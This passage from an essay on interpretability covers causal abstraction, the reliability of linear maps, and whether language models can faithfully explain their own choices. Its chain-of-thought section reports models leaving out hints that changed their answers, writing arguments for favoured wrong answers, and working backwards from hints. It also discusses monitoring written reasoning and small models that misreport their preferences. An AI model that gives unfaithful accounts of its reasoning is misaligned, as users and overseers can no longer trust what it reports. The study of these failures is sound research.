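A more useful failure was the map's low accuracy on test sentences containing names that were absent from its training data. The map had evidently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read the variable. A match that holds for unfamiliar names, or for washing machines from a new manufacturer, is therefore much better evidence than one that holds only for examples like those used in training. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a general map.

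Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction explains nothing without an assumption about how networks store information. They advise restricting the search to linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Without such a reason, researchers face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Evidence is growing that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear search may miss those, but a search that permits more complicated maps may find concepts that aren't there. No one has a principled rule for how complicated a map to allow.

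### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the restriction is not a complete defence. A linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's state, one that separates the inputs by some feature and another that steers the output. Swapping the first then also moves the second, so the feature appears to control the output.

The shop's energy ratings can illustrate this. Suppose that a layer records A's lead, s, and also a number e, which is +1 if A has the better energy rating and −1 if B has it. Only s affects the choice. An engineer proposes that the network favours efficient machines, and a search finds a map whose first coordinate lies halfway between the two directions. Swapping that coordinate gives a new lead of:

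s′ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 + (e₂ − e₁)/2

Here s₁ and e₁ come from the original pair, and s₂ and e₂ from the pair that supplies the swapped value. Suppose A leads by 0.4 in both pairs, but has the better rating only in the original. The new lead is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the network picks B. The engineer would conclude that the network switched to B because A lost the better rating, although the rating affects none of the network's decisions. Changing e alone would reveal the mistake, because the choice would stay the same.

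Sutter and Yao's team proved that suitable linear maps exist whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction steers the output strongly enough. A similar result holds under stricter conditions for maps that only rotate the coordinates. The team then found a map in a one-billion-parameter version of the language model Pythia by which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to determine whether the verb was singular or plural. Under this map, "the man" went with "is" and "the woman" with "are", although English has no such rule and the model does not follow one.

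Nobody would have believed that account, so it could do little harm. Their second case is more worrying because researchers had thought its account plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, might do the same. If so, copying in the "carry" variable from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

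Maps that only rotate the coordinates could not reliably produce this effect, but maps that could also stretch and skew two of the coordinates worked well in several layers. However, when the researchers removed those two coordinates from the layer, Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition hardly changed.

| Condition | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Llama unaltered | 99.1% |
| Without the two coordinates that the search found | 98.8% |
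| Without two random coordinates (average of ten trials) | 99.12% |

If Llama had needed those coordinates to carry, removing them should have ruined many of its sums. Other parts of the network may have taken over, since language models can compensate for damage, so the researchers call the result strong evidence but not proof. Another reason for doubt is that, with the same kind of map, they could use the supposed carry variable to change answers by amounts other than ten, which carrying does not do.

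Researchers disagree about whether a swap is misleading merely because it uses an unusual pathway. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion, in which a swap activates a normally dormant direction. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can overlap with parts of the state that later layers ignore. Sutter and Yao's team answer that their cases are different because they connect two unrelated concepts. It is easy to show that gender and verb number are unrelated, but for a variable such as the carry, someone has to show this for the two directions involved. Sutter and colleagues admit that "unrelated" is hard to define precisely in a large network.

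Given their results, linear maps are still useful, but claims based on them need stronger evidence. High accuracy on swaps shows that an investigator can control the output through the proposed variable. To show that the network itself uses the variable, the investigator also has to remove it and find that the behaviour suffers, or change its supposed parts separately. The same checks are worth running on claims such as the one in the subtitle of *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

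Lorenz and Tull suggest a different kind of restriction. The usual definition compares the two models' results under interventions. Their stronger version also requires each mechanism in the high-level model to correspond to particular components of the network that do the same job. In the shop, the engineer would have to find the part that turns decibels into n, the part that turns prices into p and the part that adds n and p. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often real abstractions will meet this condition.

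### Several accounts can pass the same test

Even if researchers agree on which maps to allow and an account passes every test, a different account might pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happens, using networks small enough that they could try every possibility.

One of these networks had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is. Both ways always give the same outputs, but through different intermediate steps.

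Méloux and colleagues first proposed algorithms and then looked for where the network might implement each one. They tested only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly under swaps, each in several places. Next they worked in the opposite direction. They looked for a circuit, which is a part of the network that can do the whole task, and then for a meaning for each of its units. Many circuits computed XOR without error, and each could be interpreted consistently in several ways.

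Two explanations can differ in detail or purpose without conflicting. Méloux and colleagues therefore counted them as incompatible only if both aimed to explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but either proposed different algorithms or located the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Suppose a network larger than the one in the shop contained enough information to fit two accounts, one in which it adds contributions and one in which it compares scores. Both accounts give the same choice for every pair of machines, so a customer who wants to know why the system chose A rather than B can rely on the answer about noise without knowing which account is correct.

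The difference matters more to a developer who wants to change the network. A developer who believes the network calculates the effect of noise in only one place might try to correct the calculation there. If the network also does the calculation elsewhere, the correction may work only some of the time. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to know how the cause led to the choice.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network, without expecting a unique one. People who need a single explanation to feel that they understand could impose stricter criteria. A third response is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. The Llama result favours the third, because removing the coordinates revealed a problem that the swaps had missed.

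### Looking for an account without guessing it first

Alignment search can only test an algorithm that somebody has thought of. For washing machines or two-digit sums, people can guess what a network might do because they know how to do the task themselves. Saulus and colleagues point out that such guesses become impossible when a network is trained on something people do not fully understand, such as how proteins fold.

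They propose to learn the high-level model from measurements of the low-level one. They mainly assume that many low-level variables have the same causes and the same effects. For example, a group of units might all respond to noise and all influence the recommendation. One hidden factor can then represent the group. They prove that if a small set of factors governs the low-level variables in this way, the model of the factors is a causal abstraction of the low-level model.

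To ensure that the data determine a single set of factors, they also assume that each factor has some low-level variables that affect only that factor, and others that only that factor affects. They call these variables anchors, and nobody has to know in advance which variables they are. Under further assumptions, the method can recover the whole high-level model, apart from simple differences in how it is written. This addresses the finding that many accounts fit, but only by assuming that the network has a convenient structure. They tested the theory on simulated systems where they knew the right answer. For a real network that does arithmetic, they could only inspect the factors and judge whether those factors made sense.

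The method also doesn't label the factors it finds. If it found two in the shop's network, an engineer would still have to vary the machines' noise and price to learn which factor was which.

### How many swaps are enough

A separate weakness is that researchers often report a single accuracy figure from however many swaps they happened to run. Asiaee treats each experiment as a sample from all the swaps that could have been made, and calculates how far the true accuracy may lie from the measured one. If a researcher fixes the number of tests m in advance, then to be within ε of the true figure, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong, it is enough that:

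m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of five percentage points and a 5% chance of error, this means 738 swaps. A margin of one point needs 18,445.

The formula does not hold if a researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Because people do watch their experiments as they run, Asiaee also gives wider margins that remain valid however often someone looks. With the simplest version, the margin after 738 swaps is about eleven points instead of five. Methods that account for how much the results vary reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in his experiments. Researchers also often look for failures. If they deliberately sample more of the swaps that seem likely to fail, a correction ensures that the estimate still applies to the original question.

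That question has to specify the swaps, because an account's accuracy depends on which ones are made. Giving each high-level variable a 10% chance of being replaced tests the account under mild disturbances. A 50% chance is a much harsher test, and the same network may score differently on it. In the shop, an engineer who swapped noise values only between very similar machines would rarely see a choice change and could report a high score for almost any account.

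Certificates of this kind show whether a score is stable, but not what it means. If a map has joined the energy rating to A's lead, more swaps will only increase confidence that the map can flip the choice. The certificates do make it harder to mistake luck for a finding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider demand for interpretability claims that others can reproduce or prove false, and the certificates meet part of that demand.

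### Comparing two networks without interpreting either

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid having to choose an account by asking the narrower question of whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. If a small network works in the same way as a large one, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

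The method first makes variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task, so a variant should still work in the same way as its original. It then compares the internal representations of the variants and the originals by measuring how well a linear transformation can turn one set into another. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the variants always resemble their own originals more closely, as expected if the two networks work differently. A score of 1 means they are equally likely to resemble either network more closely, as expected if the two work in the same way.

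Sun and Toneva checked the score on networks they had built by hand, so they knew how each one worked. Each network decided whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Across 600 networks based on these designs, the score was high between networks with the same design. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting designs, so it also reflected the broader similarity among the sorting designs.

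They next compared Pythia models with OpenAI's GPT-2 models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had concluded that the models within each family use the same circuit and that the two families use different ones. The average scores were consistent with those conclusions, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain.

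These tests show that some differences between algorithms can be measured in the network, even though several descriptions may fit each network. They also rely on earlier interpretability work, because someone must know which parts of a network are irrelevant before altering them. A high score doesn't explain why either network chose Juana, so a person still has to interpret one of the networks to find out.

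### Where the symbols are

The high-level model in the shop bears on the claim that causal explanation needs symbols, because it is itself symbolic, or very nearly symbolic. It consists of two named quantities and a rule for combining them that applies to any pair of machines. Sun and Toneva likewise say that to explain how a language model predicts text, a researcher would have to write "a symbolic, end-to-end algorithm".

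But the terms belong to the investigator's description. The network has h₁ and h₂, each of which mixes two quantities, and no separate component that stores the word "noise" or a written rule for adding. Similarly, the temperature of a gas explains why a balloon expands, although the gas contains no label giving its temperature. If the swaps, the removals and the tests on unfamiliar cases all come out as predicted, the network has the causal structure that the symbols describe. In that case, the premise that only symbols can represent causes seems to rest on confusing the description of a mechanism with the mechanism itself.

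A defender of the symbolic view can object by citing the theorem on non-linear maps. If a flexible enough map can find an algorithm in a network with random weights, the symbols in that case come from the investigator, and perhaps they always do. The objection is right about unrestricted maps. It is much weaker when the map is simple, works on new inputs and identifies something the network needs, because such a map has little capacity to supply the algorithm itself. Researchers have seldom met all these conditions at once for large language models, and the example of Llama's carry variable shows that an account can look convincing when it meets only some of them.

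The defender might also count a successful account as support for their view. A pattern that keeps the same meaning across inputs and combines with others in a regular way has much of what makes something a symbol. The noise contribution doesn't meet the definition used here because it varies continuously, and a symbol must be discrete. A carry variable with only two values would come closer, if a network had one. Causal abstraction is one tool for testing experimentally whether language models contain such variables.

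Even a perfect account of this kind would not enable the network to explain its own decisions. An engineer who has found n and p inside the network can tell the customer that noise was the deciding factor, but that explanation comes from the engineer. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses interchange interventions to train a separate language model that explains a classifier's decisions in words, so the explanation still comes from a second system.

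## Training a system to state its own reasons

The fourth position is that a network can learn to explain its own choices in words, without an engineer or a second model explaining them for it. The network has an advantage over an outside explainer because it already contains whatever produced the choice. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that a model needs less data to learn to explain itself than to learn to explain another model.

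Language models already produce reasons without special training. Many write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If those steps were an accurate account of what led to the answer, the models would need little further training to give their own reasons.

### Reasons that leave out what made the difference

Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a hint to a question. Suppose the model answers B without the hint, but answers C when given a hint that favours C. Only the hint changed, so the experimenter knows it is why the model chose C rather than B, and a faithful explanation has to mention it.

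Miles Turpin and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which they reordered the answer options in the prompt to favour one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured option, and their explanations never mentioned the reordering. When the reordering favoured a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

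Newer models have the same problem. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and in 10,276 cases a hint influenced the answer. The share of these cases in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

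Models also mentioned some kinds of hint more often than others. They mentioned a user's opinion in 53.9% of the cases where it had influenced them, but a hint that appealed to consistency in only 35.5%. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. This much variation means that learned networks don't inevitably leave out the real cause. But even the best model in the study omitted it about one time in ten, and a reader of its explanation could not have told when.

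The percentages depend on how researchers classify explanations. Young applied three classification methods to the same cases and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Chance can also affect the results, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models maths problems they had previously got wrong, with a hint towards the right answer, and kept the cases in which they switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. When the models retried these problems without a hint, they solved 59% of them. Many of the switches might therefore have happened without the hint, and the paper does not claim that the models started from the hinted answer and wrote reasoning to fit it. Young reduced this problem by using settings meant to make each model's answers repeatable.

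In a keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. But the final answers may omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the preceding reasoning. Either way, a customer who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

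### Written reasoning as a cause of the answer

A chain of thought, unlike an explanation given afterwards, can affect the model's answer because the model reads its own text as it continues. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested how much it does so by cutting chains short, paraphrasing them and inserting mistakes. According to Young, the effect on the final answer varied substantially between tasks.

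Even text that affects the answer may misdescribe how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* discusses a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote down an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had found this value by working backwards from the hint. In other cases, a model makes a mistake in a written step and still gets the correct answer, so some of the calculation must have taken place outside the text.

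The group that proposed the symbolic interface has warned against reading such text as a record of thought. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that producing text before the solution improves performance. They object to calling it a "reasoning trace" because the name implies that the steps resemble a person's and that reading them shows users how the model works. The text may help a model find an answer without having been written to inform anyone.

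Monitoring requires less than explanation. Someone watching for fraud or sabotage needs a system's written reasoning to contain warning signs, and Bowen Baker and colleagues have argued that it can do so even if it does not match the computation exactly. Developers cannot assume that it will, however. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

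Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues, guarantees that the written steps produce the answer. A language model translates the question into a program, and running the program gives the answer. Like AlphaProof's proofs, the program explains the result but not why the model wrote that program. Young adds that the method does not extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code.

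### Making the agent act on its own account

Another approach is to keep the network and train it so that its statements about itself affect what it does. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz at DeepMind did this in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), using an agent that searches a simulated building. Four rooms surround a central one, and each of the four contains a duck. The ducks are identical except for their tags, which read dax, gavagai, kleeg or plork. The agent receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai". It can read a duck's tag only by entering the room and facing the duck, so it has to remember what it finds. The tags usually stay the same from one round to the next, but 10% of the time they are randomly shuffled.

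The simplest way to make this agent explain itself is to add a decoder, a small network that reads the agent's memory and produces a message about where the tags are. The decoder cannot show whether the agent uses this information, just as the probes that found parts of speech in BERT could not show whether BERT used them. Changing the decoder's message would not change what the agent does.

Roy and colleagues next fed the message back into the agent at the following step. That barely helped, because the memory already contained everything in the message and the agent could ignore it. They therefore took the memory away. At some points in training, they replaced the current memory, m, with the agent's memory from the start of the episode, m₀, but kept the message, z. If x is what the agent observes, the two kinds of step are:

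ordinary step: new memory = f(x, z, m)

training intervention: new memory = f(x, z, m₀)

After the replacement, the message is the agent's only source of information about where the ducks are. The agent has to learn both to write informative messages and to act on them.

They tried three training goals for these interventions. The first rewarded the agent for collecting the right ducks after it lost its memory. The second trained it to behave as it would have with its memory intact. The third trained it to reconstruct the lost memory from the message.

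Roy and colleagues evaluate the messages for two kinds of faithfulness. A message is correlationally faithful if the agent goes to the room it names, and causally faithful if the agent goes to a different room when an experimenter changes the message. The ordinary decoder and the fed-back decoder did about as well as causal self-talk on the correlational measure, but only causal self-talk showed substantial causal faithfulness. When the message was a full sentence, the reward-based version worked best, the imitation version had a moderate effect and memory reconstruction had little. Experimenters could also guide the agent to the right duck by inserting a message with the correct location.

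When asked why it went to one room rather than another, such an agent can give the causal answer that the dax was there. But the experimenters erased the agent's memory before they changed the message. During an ordinary search the agent has both, and either might be enough to send it to the same room. The test therefore shows that the agent can act on what it says about itself, but not that it needed the message on a particular trip.

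Another risk of the reward-based version is that it trains the agent to write messages that lead to success. These messages are accurate here because the agent succeeds by knowing where the ducks are, but Roy and colleagues acknowledge that useful and faithful messages might differ in other tasks. They regard imitation as a safer target, since it rewards the message for reproducing the agent's actual behaviour. They also supplied the vocabulary and trained the messages against the true locations of the tags. The messages cover only the agent's beliefs, but a full answer to "why did you do that?" might also need its goals and plans.

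### Rewarding explanations that name the right influence

Language models already have a vocabulary, so training can concentrate on how they use it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turns the hint test into a reward. In one example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers "to be helpful". If the researchers change the text to say that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model may answer "to take credit" instead. The added word then changed the answer, so the model's explanation of the new answer should mention it.

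For each pair of questions, the reward is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion when it changed the model's answer, or leaves it out when it did not. Otherwise the reward is 0. A model that mentions the inserted word every time is rewarded in only half the examples, because the word had no effect in the other half. This is stricter than the usual hint test, which includes only cases where the hint changed the answer.

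A trained model's score was the correlation between I and M over a whole set of questions. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores 0, and one that is always right scores 1. If a model made both kinds of mistake equally often, a score of 0.66 would mean it was right in about 83% of cases.

They compared the reward with simpler training that taught a model only to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed its answer. Some insertions were random words, and others were opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

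| Insertion | Model | Yes-or-no score before training | Yes-or-no score after training | Explanation score after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama3.1-8B | −0.013 | 0.537 | 0.536 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.110 | 0.552 | 0.404 |
| User's opinion | Llama3.1-8B | 0.036 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| User's opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.032 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

A model could learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. After the yes-or-no training, models asked to explain their decision often wrote that the word had not affected it. They mentioned the word's influence only after training with the reward. The paper reports identical scores for the two kinds of training in the rows for users' opinions, so we can't tell from those scores which method works better there.

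The improvement carried over to questions from other datasets, with scores of up to 0.691, but hardly at all to other kinds of influence. The only exception was Llama, which scored 0.178 on users' opinions after training only on random words. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on users' opinions did not carry over to random words. Cheah and colleagues see Llama's result as a hint that it had partly learned a general rule to mention what mattered. For now, the training seems to work mainly for influences the designers thought of in advance.

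The procedure also makes it uncertain what the models learned. The models wrote each explanation in a new context, with the decision already filled in, so they had to infer what had caused it. Before training began, the researchers labeled which insertions affected the models' decisions. If training changed a model's decisions, some of those labels would no longer be true of it. Cheah and colleagues concede that part of the improvement may have come from the decisions moving closer to the labels rather than from better explanations.

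### Explanations that follow later changes

Out-of-date labels are less harmful than one would expect. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" The labels, or correct replies, came from the model before training. Its behaviour drifted during training despite a penalty for departing from its original answers. The trained model could therefore describe either its old behaviour, which the labels reflected, or its new behaviour, about which it had received no information.

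It mostly described the new behaviour. The researchers looked at cases where the true explanation for the old model differed from the true explanation for the new one. When the explanation matched one of them, it was usually the new one:

- 79% of the time for multiple-choice questions with hints.
- 82% of the time for moral judgements of Reddit posts, where the framing was in the first or third person.
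- 63% of the time for decisions to refuse a request, where the user's stated role varied.

They call this introspective coupling. When they removed the penalty, the coupling disappeared, and the model described its old behaviour better than its new one.

Guo and colleagues copied pieces of internal activity from one question to another to test whether the explanations and the behaviour had a common source. In the coupled model, changes that shifted the answer also shifted the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across the places they tried, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. This is better evidence of a common source than matching outputs, because it comes from interventions on the network.

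Coupled explanations can cover behaviour that no explanation in the training data describes. Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to nonsense questions about fictitious subjects, but trained it to explain only its answers to ordinary questions. The model then predicted how removing a hint would affect its answers to the nonsense questions with 90.5% accuracy, and with 79.8% accuracy for nonsense questions that were not used in training. A model without the nonsense training predicted these answers only at chance level. The effect also held when more realistic training shifted the model's behaviour, such as training on empathetic dialogue, which makes models more inclined to agree with users.

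The conditions for coupling are less clear. In one experiment, coupling required at least 70% of the training labels to match the model's current behaviour, and at 60% the explanations collapsed. Yet Qwen learned to explain itself from Llama's labels, even though the two models' explanations initially agreed on only 53% of examples. Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, but it still described its own behaviour better than Llama's. Guo and colleagues think agreement during training matters more than agreement at the start, but they also report evidence from different learning rates that this cannot be the full explanation.

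In all these tests, the question names a possible cause and the model predicts whether removing it would change the answer. A person who asks "why A rather than B?" usually wants the system to find the cause itself. Each of these models was also trained on only one kind of cause.

### Accurate reports that bypass what they describe

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, by David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau, counts a self-report as introspection only if it is faithful and has grounding. A report has grounding if it is produced by the same internal process that it describes. Someone who reports a room's temperature by looking at the calendar may be right on most days, but the report doesn't depend on the room's actual temperature, so it will be wrong when the heating breaks down.

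Language models can make the same kind of mistake about their own internal states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a certain neuron was when the model read a certain word. After ordinary training on correct examples, the reports were highly accurate. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's activity with another value and asked again. A report that depended on the neuron should have followed the new value, but for neurons in the network's later layers, the reports usually didn't. The models had learned to estimate the activity from clues in the text, which the paper calls causal bypass.

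Their remedy was to make the same interventions during training. Some of the time, they replaced the neuron's activity with a random value and trained the model to report that value. The training minimised:

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + penalty for changing the model's ordinary behaviour

The weight w sets the balance between the two kinds of error. With this training, reports followed the replaced values much more closely and remained accurate about natural ones. They also stayed more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. Tang and colleagues require accurate reports of both replaced and natural values, because a model that succeeds only on replaced values might just be detecting that something is abnormal.

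The skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training. It also required changing the part of the network that the model reported on. When the researchers trained only what came after that part, the reports were accurate about natural values but did not reflect the replaced ones. So a network trained to explain itself may differ somewhat from the one whose choices people first wanted explained.

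### Self-reports that nobody trained

A preference is harder to overwrite than a neuron's activity because it is not stored as one number in a known place. Atkinson and colleagues studied preferences in a setting that Plunkett and others had devised. A model makes choices on behalf of fictional characters, such as picking a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character has hidden weights for five attributes of the objects. During training, the model sees only pairs of objects and which one the character would choose.

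Because the weights are random, common sense cannot supply them. A character may prefer noisy hotels or small rooms. To find out what the model has learned, the researchers compare three lists of weights:

- The target weights, which determined the choices in the training data.
- The weights that best account for the choices the model makes after training.
- The weights the model gives when asked how heavily it counted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100.

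The model makes its choices and its reports in separate conversations, so it cannot infer its weights from its earlier answers. Decision performance is the correlation between the first two lists, and faithfulness is the correlation between the last two. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means that high values in one list tend to go with low values in the other.

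Atkinson and colleagues trained the Qwen3 family of models on 100 of these characters. They changed only adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model. A version with 32 billion parameters made accurate choices long before it gave accurate reports.

| Training step | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model was trained to choose and was never rewarded for its reports, but it still came to describe its preferences accurately. Plunkett's earlier work had found that models could report such preferences and that training them to do so improved their reports. This result shows that such training may not be necessary, at least in a large enough model.

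All the models, down to 0.6 billion parameters, reached a decision performance of around 0.9, but in the comparison of sizes only the largest began to report its learned preferences accurately. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had negative reporting scores, meaning that they chose well but systematically misreported why. The researchers have no firm explanation for this. In Google's Gemma 4 family, accurate reports also appeared only in the larger of the two models tested, though without the delay. The results from the small models show that a system can perform well and still give an inaccurate account of itself.

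The researchers suspected that a preference has to be stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce words to use it. When they removed the adapters layer by layer, the effects showed up five to six layers earlier in the faithful 32-billion-parameter model than in the unfaithful one. They then tested the idea on a 40-layer, 14-billion-parameter model that had not reported its preferences accurately after normal training. When they retrained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still learned to choose well, and its reports became markedly more faithful. Training only the later layers produced faithfulness around zero or below, so the improvement did not come just from training fewer weights.

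This intervention altered where the network learns, and that changed whether the reports were true. It also suggests that a developer might improve a model's self-reports without collecting examples of good explanations.

### Whether choosing and reporting share a mechanism

A faithful report could still come from a separate copy of the preferences that the choices don't use. To check for this, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, and both chose well. One started from the 32-billion-parameter model at step 3,000, and its reports were faithful, scoring above 0.9. The other started from step 1,000, and its reports scored below 0.3.

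They then estimated how much each part of the newly added adapter contributed to the model's output when the model was choosing and when it was reporting. The similarity between the two sets of estimates would be 1 if the same parts mattered in the same proportions, and close to 0 if different parts mattered. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. In both groups, reporting relied most on layer 38 of the network's 64. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but it relied most on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

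These estimates only approximate the effects of interventions, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of that effect. Together with the layer-freezing result, this is good evidence that the faithful reports were based on what the models used to choose. The method doesn't require reading the reports, so it could in principle apply to claims that nobody can check against behaviour.

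However, some of the difference in similarity could come from longer training, because every faithful model started from the later training step and every unfaithful one from the earlier step. A second test compared the characters that a single model reported on well with those it reported on badly. Similarity and faithfulness were still related, but the correlation was only 0.197, and the confidence interval nearly reached zero.

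The method also distinguishes faithful from unfaithful models only as groups, because scores for the faithful models varied so widely that some overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as evidence of faithfulness, but say that low similarity is not strong evidence against it. They say a faithful model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but does not come from the process it describes.

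The setting is also narrow. The models choose by adding up five weighted attributes, and the researchers know the correct weights because they wrote the preferences themselves. The models report only these general weights, so to explain why a model chose one hotel over another, someone would still have to apply the weights to those two hotels. That is easy for a sum of five terms, but nobody knows whether a model can report its reasons equally well when they take a more complex form.

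### What a model can put into words

The idea that a preference must be stored where the verbal parts of a network can use it fits the finding in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026). The title refers to a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. The researchers built the Jacobian lens, a tool that picks out the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize" at a given moment. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures the average effect of a model's internal activity on its later outputs across many contexts. According to the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), these reportable patterns lie within a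 band of the network's intermediate layers.

If a network can readily put only some of its activity into words, a cause outside that part could still decide its choice. The network's explanation would then have to omit that cause, and the explanation's fluency would hide the omission. Because the lens averages over many contexts, it cannot show that a concept the network could readily put into words caused a particular choice.

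*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) provides direct evidence that a network can contain information that does not appear in its reports. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight models, with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether anything had changed, with control runs in which nothing was altered. Over more than 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance. Yet a simple classifier that read the same activity correctly identified whether it had been altered 95.8% of the time in one model and 75% in another. It made no errors on test cases when it read the deepest layer before the answer.

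One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence after a real alteration. Jack Lindsey had earlier found that a larger model could sometimes report a concept that researchers had injected into its activity, so Ferrara does not extend his result to all models. Ferrara also fine-tuned one model to report these alterations. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the test used directions that were not in its training. The untrained models lacked a connection between information about the alteration and what they said, and training could supply it for this one kind of change.

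## Whether learned networks already contain causal models and symbols

Training can teach a network to report information it contains, but not causal knowledge it lacks. On the symbolic view, networks lack causal knowledge because they have no symbols to represent it with. Researchers have examined whether networks learn causal models of the world and whether anything like symbols develops inside them.

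### Why an agent that adapts must have a causal model

When a truck's brake lights go off, the truck usually moves soon afterwards. A self-driving car that has learned only this association will do well until it meets trucks with broken brake lights, and then it will predict that parked trucks are about to move. To avoid this error, the car needs to represent the fact that the lights do not make trucks move.

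In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They measure how well an agent adapts by its regret, which is how far its expected success falls short of the best possible. The result holds regardless of how the agent is built or trained.

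The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant amount. They also include mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens with known probabilities. In the exact version of the theorem, the agent makes the best decision after every such change. One can then work out from its decisions which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for all the variables that affect its success.

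The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one action to the other. Suppose a truck blocks a car's view of a traffic light. Waiting is worth 1 if the truck moves soon and 0 if it does not, and overtaking is worth the reverse. An examiner wants to find p, the probability that the truck moves soon if someone sets the light to green. If the car waits when told about the green light, the examiner learns only that p is at least 0.5.

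The examiner therefore uses a mixture. With probability q someone sets the light to green, and otherwise someone holds the truck still. The car knows q but not which of the two happened. The advantage of waiting over overtaking is:

q(2p − 1) − (1 − q)

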